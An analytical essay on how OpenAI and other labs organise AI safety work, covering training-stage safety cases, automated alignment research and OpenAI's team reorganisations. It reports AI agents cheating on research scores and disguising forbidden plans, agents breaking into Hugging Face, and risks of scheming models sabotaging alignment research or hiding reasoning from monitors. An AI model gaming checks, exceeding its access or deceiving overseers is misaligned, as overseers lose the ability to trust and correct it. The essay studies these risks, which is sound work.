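OpenAI has also begun to ask for a written argument before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Other industries with serious accident risks already rely on safety cases, which cover a system from its development until after it enters use (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case written only for launch does not cover the development stage.

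OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. This is a significant admission from a company that relies on continuity, because it means the evidence for the last model can't simply be reused for the next.

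The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* described some of the details. Under the guidelines, developers should check whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set limits beyond which training may not go ahead. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. Otherwise, training might teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and people would learn less from reading it. Here, research on keeping models monitorable directly affects how a company trains its next product.

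According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. The run's leaders are directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

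OpenAI wrote these guidelines for itself and is only starting to apply them. The Indian Express noted that they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, though OpenAI's November reviews do cover those stages. A model might pass its training review and then cause trouble as soon as employees connect it to their tools, as the long-running model did.

### What an earlier deadline changes

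The events of 2026 give some support to treating the two kinds of safety work as one research problem. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reported that their first assessments would concentrate on models in training and internal use. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims:

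- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to try.
- They have not tried during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

In 2023 OpenAI would have given questions like these to its Superalignment team, with four years to answer them, but Apollo has only four months and must use existing models. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement doesn't give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo may also only have time to identify which claims it can't assess.

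For most safety work, though, the clearest change is an earlier deadline. Engineers who build monitors and sandboxes for the next model used to be able to aim for its launch. Now they have to be ready before a frontier training run, and so do researchers who study whether a model might hide its intentions. The main exception is work to stop customers from misusing a model. The public can't ask an unreleased model how to make a nerve agent, so training it to refuse can wait until shortly before release, as long as nobody steals the model first.

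Slow research is more likely to miss the earlier deadline, when employees start to use a model, than the release date. Suppose that a laboratory expects to release a model in June 2028 whose work people can't check, and that it will have the model eight months before then, as OpenAI had GPT-4. It would need a way to supervise the model by October 2027, when employees start to use it, and perhaps earlier for training. An 18-month project that starts in December 2026 would finish in time for the release but eight months too late for internal use. Moving the researchers into the product team would help only if they worked faster there. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to start the project earlier or keep the model out of use until the research was ready.

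## Whether AI systems can take over the slow research

If a laboratory's research on supervising a model would finish eight months too late, the laboratory could also try having AI do the research faster. Both sides of the argument over the split depend on whether this can work. If AI systems can do research that takes people years, people only need to make the first such system trustworthy. That system will probably be one of the next several models, so most of the effort should go into those models, and a laboratory loses little by dropping its slow projects. If AI can't do the research, a laboratory that drops it now won't be able to resume it later, because the people who understood it will have moved to other work. Nesov's case for keeping unfinished agendas also assumes that AI will be able to continue them.

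The worst case for safety lies between these two. AI might greatly speed up the development of stronger systems but do much less for the research needed to control them.

### The automated alignment researcher

OpenAI built its 2023 Superalignment plan around an automated alignment researcher, and the idea outlived the team. It has four steps:

1. Train an AI system to do alignment research about as well as a person.
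2. Check that the system isn't working against its developers and that people can rely on its results.
3. Run many copies of it.
4. Use the copies to align a somewhat stronger system, which then helps to align the next one.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the last step as a chain. Each generation of agents works with people to estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the next generation, which then helps to assess the one after it. The plan is attractive because people only have to align a system near their own level, and every later step is small.

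The first step assumes that AI will acquire all the skills of a researcher at about the same time. An AI might run experiments as well as a person long before it can tell which experiments matter, and it might become dangerous before it becomes useful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before the company claimed to have a system as good as a research intern.

At the second step, a scheming system could sabotage the research meant to expose it. Even a system with no hidden plan might prioritise approval over truth. According to Wiblin's summary of a lecture series by Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

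The third step adds less than it seems to, because copies of one model share its blind spots. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next system isn't scheming, and each had a 30% chance of missing any scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten miss it because they rely on the same false assumption, that chance is at least 5%, and running a thousand more copies won't bring it below that.

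In the fourth step, the risk recurs with each assessment. If each one has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Believing in it until better evidence arrived did physicists no harm, but a developer that wrongly judges a scheming system to be safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

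Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the agents are honest and don't sabotage the research. If the agents find no solution, developers will at least know it. The greater danger is research that looks convincing but is wrong. They expect AI's errors to be harder to catch than human researchers' errors, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss, as Leike had said of RLHF. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Eventually the agents' arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

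### Ten faults with a score

AI can already do some alignment research when a benchmark measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner asked Claude agents to reduce ten faults, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The study came largely from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so it is partly Anthropic's test of its own product.

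For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and tried again.

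For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with humans covered seven of the faults. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, supplied 30 ideas and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

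Chen and his co-authors don't treat the people's and agents' results as directly comparable, because the people submitted an idea and never saw its score, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is partly due to luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, so the agents had little to beat. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

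In a part of the study relevant to Nesov's argument, thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of agents first read the same survey of published research, so the result doesn't show that AI can do without human agendas. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the agents' score from 29.4% of the possible improvement to 20.7%, which suggests that years of earlier research helped. The researchers' ideas were also for quick training fixes, which are very different from a half-finished theory of superintelligence.

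Chen's team also tried something close to the fourth step of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. That score is impressive for 60 hours' work, but Sonnet 5 had used that same audit to guide its improvements, and the audit covered only the ten known faults.

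Reviewers confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the final reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Chen's team warns that an agent more intent on high scores could tamper with the evaluation.

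### Two questions without a score

The same model did badly on open questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional credit for renting chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference.

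They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering almost entirely alone, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines. Their judgement was much worse. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

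A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have favoured their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change society slowly, were both on the team. The team did publish the reviews, and before the experiment it asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and most wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering.

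The presence of a score probably explains a large part of the difference between the two studies, since both used Claude Opus 4.8. But the agents in Chen's study also worked in teams, could try hundreds of ideas that took few resources to test, and didn't have to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Newer models may also do better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. But that benchmark tests whether an AI can get a known answer from the original code and data, which is much easier than finding a new one.

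### What the companies measure

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says such a system could also do safety and alignment research.

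According to OpenAI's own measurements, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of its research staff by mid-August. OpenAI also found that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, but only when it could find a clear outcome, so the success rates leave out much of the research that is hardest to judge. High-level planning made up a very small part of the agents' output.

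Anthropic published its own index eleven days later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from Slack messages and other internal records that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It found no work at AL5.

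Records may be better evidence than staff surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report because answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. But the index is also self-reported, and it doesn't show how much of the work that Claude leads is slow safety research, so the 26% could consist almost entirely of well-specified jobs.

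By Anthropic's figures, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development went to safety in one week in July. The share was higher, about 12%, for the part of that work driven by AI, but most of the computing power for that part still went to other research and development.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that could show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it does. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's November investigation at Anthropic went further than most, but it measured how fast the company's models were improving, not how fast safety research was. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote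 in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

### Why safety research may fall behind

Engineers working on capabilities can usually measure their progress by training a model, testing it, changing the training and testing it again. For a system too capable for people to check, the most important question is whether it would turn on people when it had the chance, and nobody can safely test that by giving it the chance. Researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or deliberately misaligned models, and no benchmark can grade their judgement of what the results imply about the real system. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) similarly says that researchers can quantify common alignment failures, but that measuring the success of alignment research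 is "enormously challenging".

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, Forethought, November 2026) divides the work into running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over the experiments without any special effort, because they need nearly the same skills as capabilities research. The second type, conceptual work, is harder to automate because nothing reliably signals progress. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, and in Chen's study people had done most of that before the agents started.

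AI could speed up safety research but speed up capabilities research more. Suppose it makes scored work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A three-year safety project that is half scored work would then take about 20 months, and a three-year capabilities project that is nine-tenths scored work would take about seven. If both started together, the safety project would finish sooner than it would have without AI, but more than a year after the system it was meant for.

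OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that safety work could fall behind AI development. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic warned investors in November that AI could speed up model development so much that the company could not develop and test safety measures fast enough.

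The gap may close if skills learned on scored tasks carry over to research judgement. Models already write well, for example, even though good writing has no formula. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, and so can train a model to produce it, but often can't recognise a sound conclusion about alignment. Scalable oversight might also help by breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check. But the parts may share errors, as the ten papers in the earlier example did, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no good way to combine the parts.

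Some of the slow research can't wait for AI. Handing research over safely requires a way to verify the AI's results, and finding one is itself a slow problem where progress is hard to measure. People also can't rely on the AI alone to show that it is reliable.

If AGI is near, the usual advice to a laboratory is to move its people towards quick work on the next model. But agents may soon do much of that work for a few dollars an hour wherever there is a benchmark. If so, people would add more by choosing what to measure and checking the agents. Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, yet he leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

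### Tests that could settle it

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. If reviewers regularly accepted agents' open-ended work, that would be good evidence that the gap is closing, especially if some of the questions were about alignment theory and the reviewers didn't know which papers an AI had written.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of a project that finished after their training data ends, and testing whether they can continue it as well as people did. They also suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers and counting how many get past reviewers who have AI help. Chen's team proposes training a model to predict the faults of the next generation of AI from what developers knew about the last one. If its predictions held up over several generations, they would give researchers something close to a score for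 slow research.

In all these tests, somebody eventually knows the right answer, which may not be true of research on superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting closer to that case by giving non-experts a task that only experts can judge and seeing whether AI help brings them to the experts' verdict. If AI help becomes less effective as the tasks get harder, a laboratory would have a strong reason to keep its own theorists.

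## What OpenAI merged, renamed and dissolved

Between May 2024 and July 2026 OpenAI closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, renamed its product organisation "AGI Deployment", and put its safety staff under the head of alignment. The dates are consistent with OpenAI having acted on the short-timeline argument, that future systems are too close to treat as a separate subject, but the explanations that people at OpenAI gave mostly don't support this reading.

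### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to complete its work, but it dissolved the team after ten months. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported on 17 May that the company would integrate the team's work more deeply with the rest of its research and had started doing so weeks earlier. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left that week.

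Leike publicly explained his resignation, saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also criticised OpenAI for putting too little computing power into research on steering systems much smarter than people. Outsiders can't easily check that complaint against the promised 20%, which by one account never had clear metrics. If OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem rather than the team, as Leike had said, it still owed that power to alignment research after dissolving the team.

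Leike thought OpenAI was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI". He didn't think it was closing the team because AGI was near. He had just lost an argument about resources, so his account is probably ungenerous to the company, but he had run the team and knew how much it received.

Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman replied for both of them that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and helped pioneer the science of testing AI systems for catastrophic dangers. According to Axios, he also claimed that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

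OpenAI continued its alignment research. Later that month, when its board formed a safety and security committee, the company listed John Schulman as head of alignment science, alongside separate heads of preparedness and safety systems. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw possible benefits in moving the Superalignment researchers into the broader research organisation.

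The number of people working on AGI safety was falling, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, worked at OpenAI until April 2024. In August he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were left. He thought people were "individually giving up", and didn't describe a purge or a plan. Fortune connected the departures to the company's growing focus on products. Kokotajlo has some of the shortest timelines of any well-known forecaster, and he and Leike both took AGI very seriously. Their departures fit poorly with the idea that OpenAI was reorganising around an early AGI.

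### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team did policy work on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was moving the team's members elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and that Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. Fortune also described his difficulties over research he wanted to publish, but Obsolete's *End of an Era* found little sign of ill will. Brundage thought the remaining gaps in readiness were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

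The Mission Alignment team's name was misleading, because its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman announced the team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left the company in July.

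Several reports confused this group with the alignment researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo made the same mistake. OpenAI's own wording may have encouraged the confusion. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted the company describing a team that works to keep AI systems "consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical research.

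Alignment research at OpenAI did not end when Mission Alignment closed. The company had a head of alignment science four months before Mission Alignment existed, and it had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, five months after the closure. The teams that oversee alignment for its most powerful models went through a "messy reorganization" that summer, according to a WIRED report cited in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

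### "AGI Deployment"

In spring 2026 Altman told staff that he would stop overseeing safety and security directly. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the change. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a summary of that report, safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security went to Brockman. Altman wanted to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres. The product organisation became AGI Deployment.

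The summary is a weak source, but Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* independently confirms the new name by giving Fidji Simo's title as head of AGI deployment. The name combines the two subjects that OpenAI had kept apart in 2023. Intelligibberish took the change as a sign that OpenAI believed it was close to achieving AGI.

The product organisation's new name, "AGI Deployment", could express a forecast about AGI, or it could be a grand name for a sales and product group. The accounts cited here don't favour the forecast, and the name doesn't change what any safety researcher works on in either case. Around the time of the renaming, Simo told staff to focus on the core business and not let "side quests" distract them. In May Brockman formally took over product strategy, and The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic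 future"* reported that the company wanted a simpler range of products before a possible stock market listing.

### Chen's memo

The largest change came in July 2026. Maxwell Zeff of WIRED obtained a memo in which Chen told staff that all of OpenAI's safety teams would report to Glaese. Glaese, already head of alignment and a vice-president of research, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, told colleagues he was leaving.

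Chen wrote that demands on safety were rising because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened as a result. This had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate.

Suppose that for each new model, the safety staff and the developers need two weeks to agree on who tests what and which results would stop a release. Those two weeks are about 4% of the time between models if there is one release a year, but a quarter of it if there is one every eight weeks. Putting both groups under one manager might shorten the process.

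Chen's argument for merging teams depends on how often OpenAI releases models, not on how soon AGI will come. A company whose leaders expected AGI in 2050 would have the same coordination problem if it released a model every two months. The problem would not arise at a company whose leaders expected AGI in 2028 but planned to spend the whole time on one very large model.

AGI timelines and release cycles could still be related. Faster AI progress makes frequent releases possible and also leads forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Both would then shorten together, and an observer could easily mistake one for the cause of the other. Chen may also believe that AGI is close and have seen no need to mention it in a note about reporting lines. WIRED published only extracts of that note.

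Chen gave a slightly different reason in a public statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also carried. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This fits with the point that some safeguards now have to be ready before training begins. It is a claim about when in a model's life the danger starts, and someone could accept it without having any view on when AGI will arrive.

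### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, had already changed leaders several times. Aleksander Madry set it up in 2023. He moved to another research role the following summer, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who led an internal safety advisory group, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work".

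In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000. The post was in the Safety Systems organisation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to take the job in February 2026 and held it for about five months.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over separate subjects such as biological and cyber risks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported Brockman as saying that OpenAI's technical advances required stronger safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The company also reportedly cited streamlining before its listing.

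"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget apologised for its original article and wrote that, as it understood the matter, the only change was Scandinaro's departure from the top post.

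The Next Web left *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) online and added a note setting out the denial. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputed that the work had been divided among senior staff by subject.

Both sides agree that the work continues, with different people leading different parts, and that Scandinaro no longer runs all of it. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. Outsiders can't tell how new the arrangement is. If Engadget is right, the subject leaders were probably already in place and lost only their shared manager, but if the Financial Times is right, OpenAI broke up a working team. Either way, the catastrophic-risk staff now report to the head of safety, who has many other duties, instead of to someone whose only job was catastrophic risk.

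This matters most when a model comes close to a dangerous threshold. The Next Web observed that one named team used to be responsible for deciding what to do then, and that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow down work on Astra in August. OpenAI partly answered in November, saying that its safety advisory group may review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to either step, but it does show that such decisions can go beyond Jain.

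OpenAI moved Scandinaro from leading a broad team to studying the implications of AI that improves itself, a narrower question about more advanced AI. Under the old division, this is clearly work on future systems, which fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI had stopped treating future systems as a separate subject.

### Changes since October 2026

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called policy violations. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major releases, resigned that month and published an essay saying that OpenAI's culture was broken.

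Madry then returned to OpenAI, which he had left in May. When he left, he thought the most important thing was to make AI more useful to people. According to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he announced on 19 October that AI had since entered "a different regime of AI progress". Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that he now wanted to make the safety of increasingly capable AI a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to return and help work out how the pace of progress should affect OpenAI's strategy. Altman welcomed him back and referred to the challenges "as we confront superintelligence".

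A month later Pachocki wrote that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported this as part of his case for industry-wide capability limits. His essay leaves little doubt that at least one of OpenAI's most senior people has short timelines for automated AI research, though he was not explaining a reorganisation.

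### Whether timelines caused the changes

The table sets each change beside the reason that OpenAI or its staff gave and the most plausible alternative.

| Date | Unit | Change | Stated reason | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Researchers joined other research teams | Deeper integration | Dispute over priorities and computing power; both leaders leaving |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Team closed and staff moved | None that mentions timelines | Its head leaving; growing focus on products |
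| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Seven staff moved to other teams | None that mentions timelines | Concentration on the core business |
| Spring 2026 | Product organisation | New name, AGI Deployment | None that mentions timelines | Marketing before a listing |
| Spring 2026 | Safety and security | Safety went to Chen, security to Brockman | Altman's work on capital and data centres | Preparation for a listing |
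| July 2026 | Safety and research | All safety teams began reporting to Glaese | Faster training and shorter release cycles | Company-wide consolidation |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | Head moved; subject leaders report to Jain; closure in dispute | Deeper integration; streamlining | Planned listing |
| October 2026 | Chief scientist's strategy work | Madry returned | A new "regime" of AI progress | Recent incidents and resignations |

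No public explanation for closing or merging a team cites an early date for AGI. OpenAI came closest in August, when it wrote that rapid progress in its internal research, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities had made its work on safeguards more urgent. That was a reason to improve monitoring, alignment and containment during training, but the company could have done so with its old teams.

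People don't always write down their real reasons, so the lack of a statement doesn't settle the question. But OpenAI's history also counts against the idea that short timelines ended the split. Belief in short timelines had helped create it, since OpenAI justified the Superalignment team in 2023 partly by saying that superintelligence might arrive within the decade. When Pachocki, Madry and Altman spoke of fast progress in October 2026, the result was again separate work, with one person specially assigned to think ahead. On this evidence, people at OpenAI who feel that powerful AI is close are at least as likely to set up separate work on it as to merge that work with the rest.

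Departures explain the 2024 changes better. AGI Readiness closed as its leader left, and Superalignment lost both of its leaders in the week its closure became public. Superalignment's order of events is less clear, because OpenAI said the integration had begun weeks before. Leike may have left partly because he could see it happening. In July 2026, too, Zeff described Heidecke's exit as following the reorganisation, so the exit can't simply have caused the reorganisation. Brockman told CNBC that exits from OpenAI in general were not unusual and that the company only attracts more attention than others, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

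OpenAI was under pressure to ship products throughout the period. Leike and Kokotajlo described this pressure in 2024, and by March 2026 "side quests" was the phrase for everything outside the core business. The pressure explains why teams without a product would struggle to keep staff and computing power. It explains the July merger less well, because the merger put the safety teams under a research executive rather than the product organisation. Chen's complaint about release cycles does link the merger to products, since a company under less pressure to ship could also have solved the coordination problem by shipping less often.

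The planned listing can't explain much about the 2024 changes. OpenAI had filed for it confidentially by July 2026, more than two years after it dissolved Superalignment. The listing could reasonably explain the 2026 changes, since a company about to sell shares wants to look lean, and OpenAI was also replacing commercial executives that summer. But investors also dislike safety scandals, which gave OpenAI a reason not to close a catastrophic-risk team a few weeks after an attack on another company. That may partly explain why OpenAI was so quick to deny closing it.

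In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its robotics team, which has nothing to do with AI safety. Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the research went to Chen, and the applied work and hardware went to Brockman. OpenAI said that its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation. The company seems to have a general habit of moving specialists into a few large groups, so the safety merger would be expected even if nobody at OpenAI had a view on when AGI will arrive.

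Short timelines could still be a reason to merge teams, since separate teams for separate problems make less sense if one general model will soon do every kind of work and pose most of the dangers. But this argument depends on what sort of AI is coming, and it would support the same structure if progress took twenty years. OpenAI took a similar position in 2025, when it wrote that it moves forward in incremental steps "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states". A company with that philosophy has little use for a team that starts from superintelligence and works back to the present, however close superintelligence may be.

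Short timelines were therefore probably part of the background to the 2026 changes and a direct reason for Madry's return. Scandinaro's new assignment also looks like a response to fast progress, although OpenAI has not said so. A quarrel over priorities and the loss of the teams' leaders explain the 2024 closures much better than short timelines do. The best available explanation for the July merger is Chen's own, which concerns workload.

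OpenAI's new safety requirements are slowing its releases, which may show whether short release cycles were the main reason for the merger. If they were, that reason is now getting weaker, and OpenAI could more easily run separate teams again. If it keeps the merged structure through a year of slower releases, there is probably another reason, which could be the need to have safeguards ready before training starts, or just reluctance to reorganise the same people again.

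## Whether shared research needs a shared team

OpenAI's July 2026 merger put all its safety staff under one manager, but researchers can work on the same problem without sharing a manager. Suppose one group builds a monitor for a new model and another group tries to get past it. Both need to know how the model might hide what it is doing, and they would learn a lot by exchanging results every day. But if they share a manager who has also promised a launch date, that manager may not welcome a successful attack on the monitor. Putting everyone in one team is the strongest of the three conclusions people draw from short timelines, and believing that current and future systems pose a single research problem isn't enough to justify it.

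### How other laboratories divide the work

Google DeepMind formed an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment in February 2024, with one team for AGI safety and another for the safety of Gemini, the company's current family of models. The two teams had the same leadership.

In September 2026 Google moved a different group away from the developers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would leave DeepMind for Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), the group tests Google's models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Several members worried about losing their independence and access to DeepMind's developers. Helen King,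 who leads the team, said its work, access and staffing would not change. Neither outlet reported a similar move for the AGI safety or Gemini safety teams.

Google said it wanted to bring safety and responsibility teams together so that they would have more influence on its models and products. Chen gave much the same reason for moving OpenAI's safety staff closer to model development. Since the two companies used the same argument for opposite moves, a company can't decide where to put its safety staff just from wanting them to have more influence.

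Alphabet, Google's parent company, also separated long-term work from daily management in its senior leadership. Demis Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* quoted a memo in which Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, wrote that Hassabis could now put "his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI". The job covers far more than safety, but Hassabis thinks AGI is close, and Alphabet responded by freeing him from product deadlines.

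Anthropic has an Alignment Science team, which researches how to align more capable systems, and separate Safeguards teams, which deal mainly with misuse of Claude. The division isn't strict, because alignment researchers also help assess new models before release. Bowman's "bumpers" strategy depends on this kind of involvement.

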